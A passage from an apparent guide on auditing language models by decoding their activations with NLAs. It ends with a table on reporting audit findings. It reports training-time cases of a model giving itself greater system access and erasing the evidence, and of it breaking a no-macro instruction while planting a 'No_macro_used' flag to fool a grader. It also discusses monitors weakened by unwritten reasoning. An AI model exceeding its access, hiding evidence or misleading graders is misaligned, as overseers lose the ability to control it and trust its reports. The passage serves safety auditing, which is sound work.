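Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that during training, Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access to a system and then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case from its training, the Mythos model used a macro despite an instruction not to and added a variable named "No_macro_used" set to "True". The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The actions in both Mythos cases were suspicious without any decoding, and the NLA added a possible motive.

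Reading activations may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

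In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It could not identify a single root cause afterwards. This finding applies to the audits as a whole rather than to NLAs specifically, but it shows that an audit without alarming findings is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Reporting a finding

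A reader of an audit needs to be able to separate what the tool produced from what the auditor concluded. The table suggests what to include, using the SWE-bench Verified result as an example:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, as a comparison where possible | Opus 4.6's activations show signs of a test more often on SWE-bench Verified than in ordinary coding sessions |
| The decoded text, quoted | "Consistent with swebench task format" |
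| The reader and the positions | An NLA, at 50 random response tokens per transcript |
| The rule and the grader's accuracy | One accepted description flags a transcript; the grader agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions |
| The rate, and the rate where the content should be absent | 26%, against 4% (2 of 50 coding sessions) |
| What the model wrote openly | Suspicion in at most 5% of transcripts |
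| Checks that don't rely on reading more descriptions | None that confirms the suspicion; steering and realistic rewrites test only how the NLA's readings respond |
| The main rival explanation | The NLA may be describing the format of the task |
| The effect on behaviour | Not established by these measurements |
| What would change the conclusion | A model that sees only the text reports signs of a test equally often |

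The report should also state how many layers, prompts and question wordings the auditor tried, because a striking description is more likely to turn up by chance in a long search. If the audit found nothing, the most useful addition is the share of planted secrets that the same procedure detects in models trained in several different ways.
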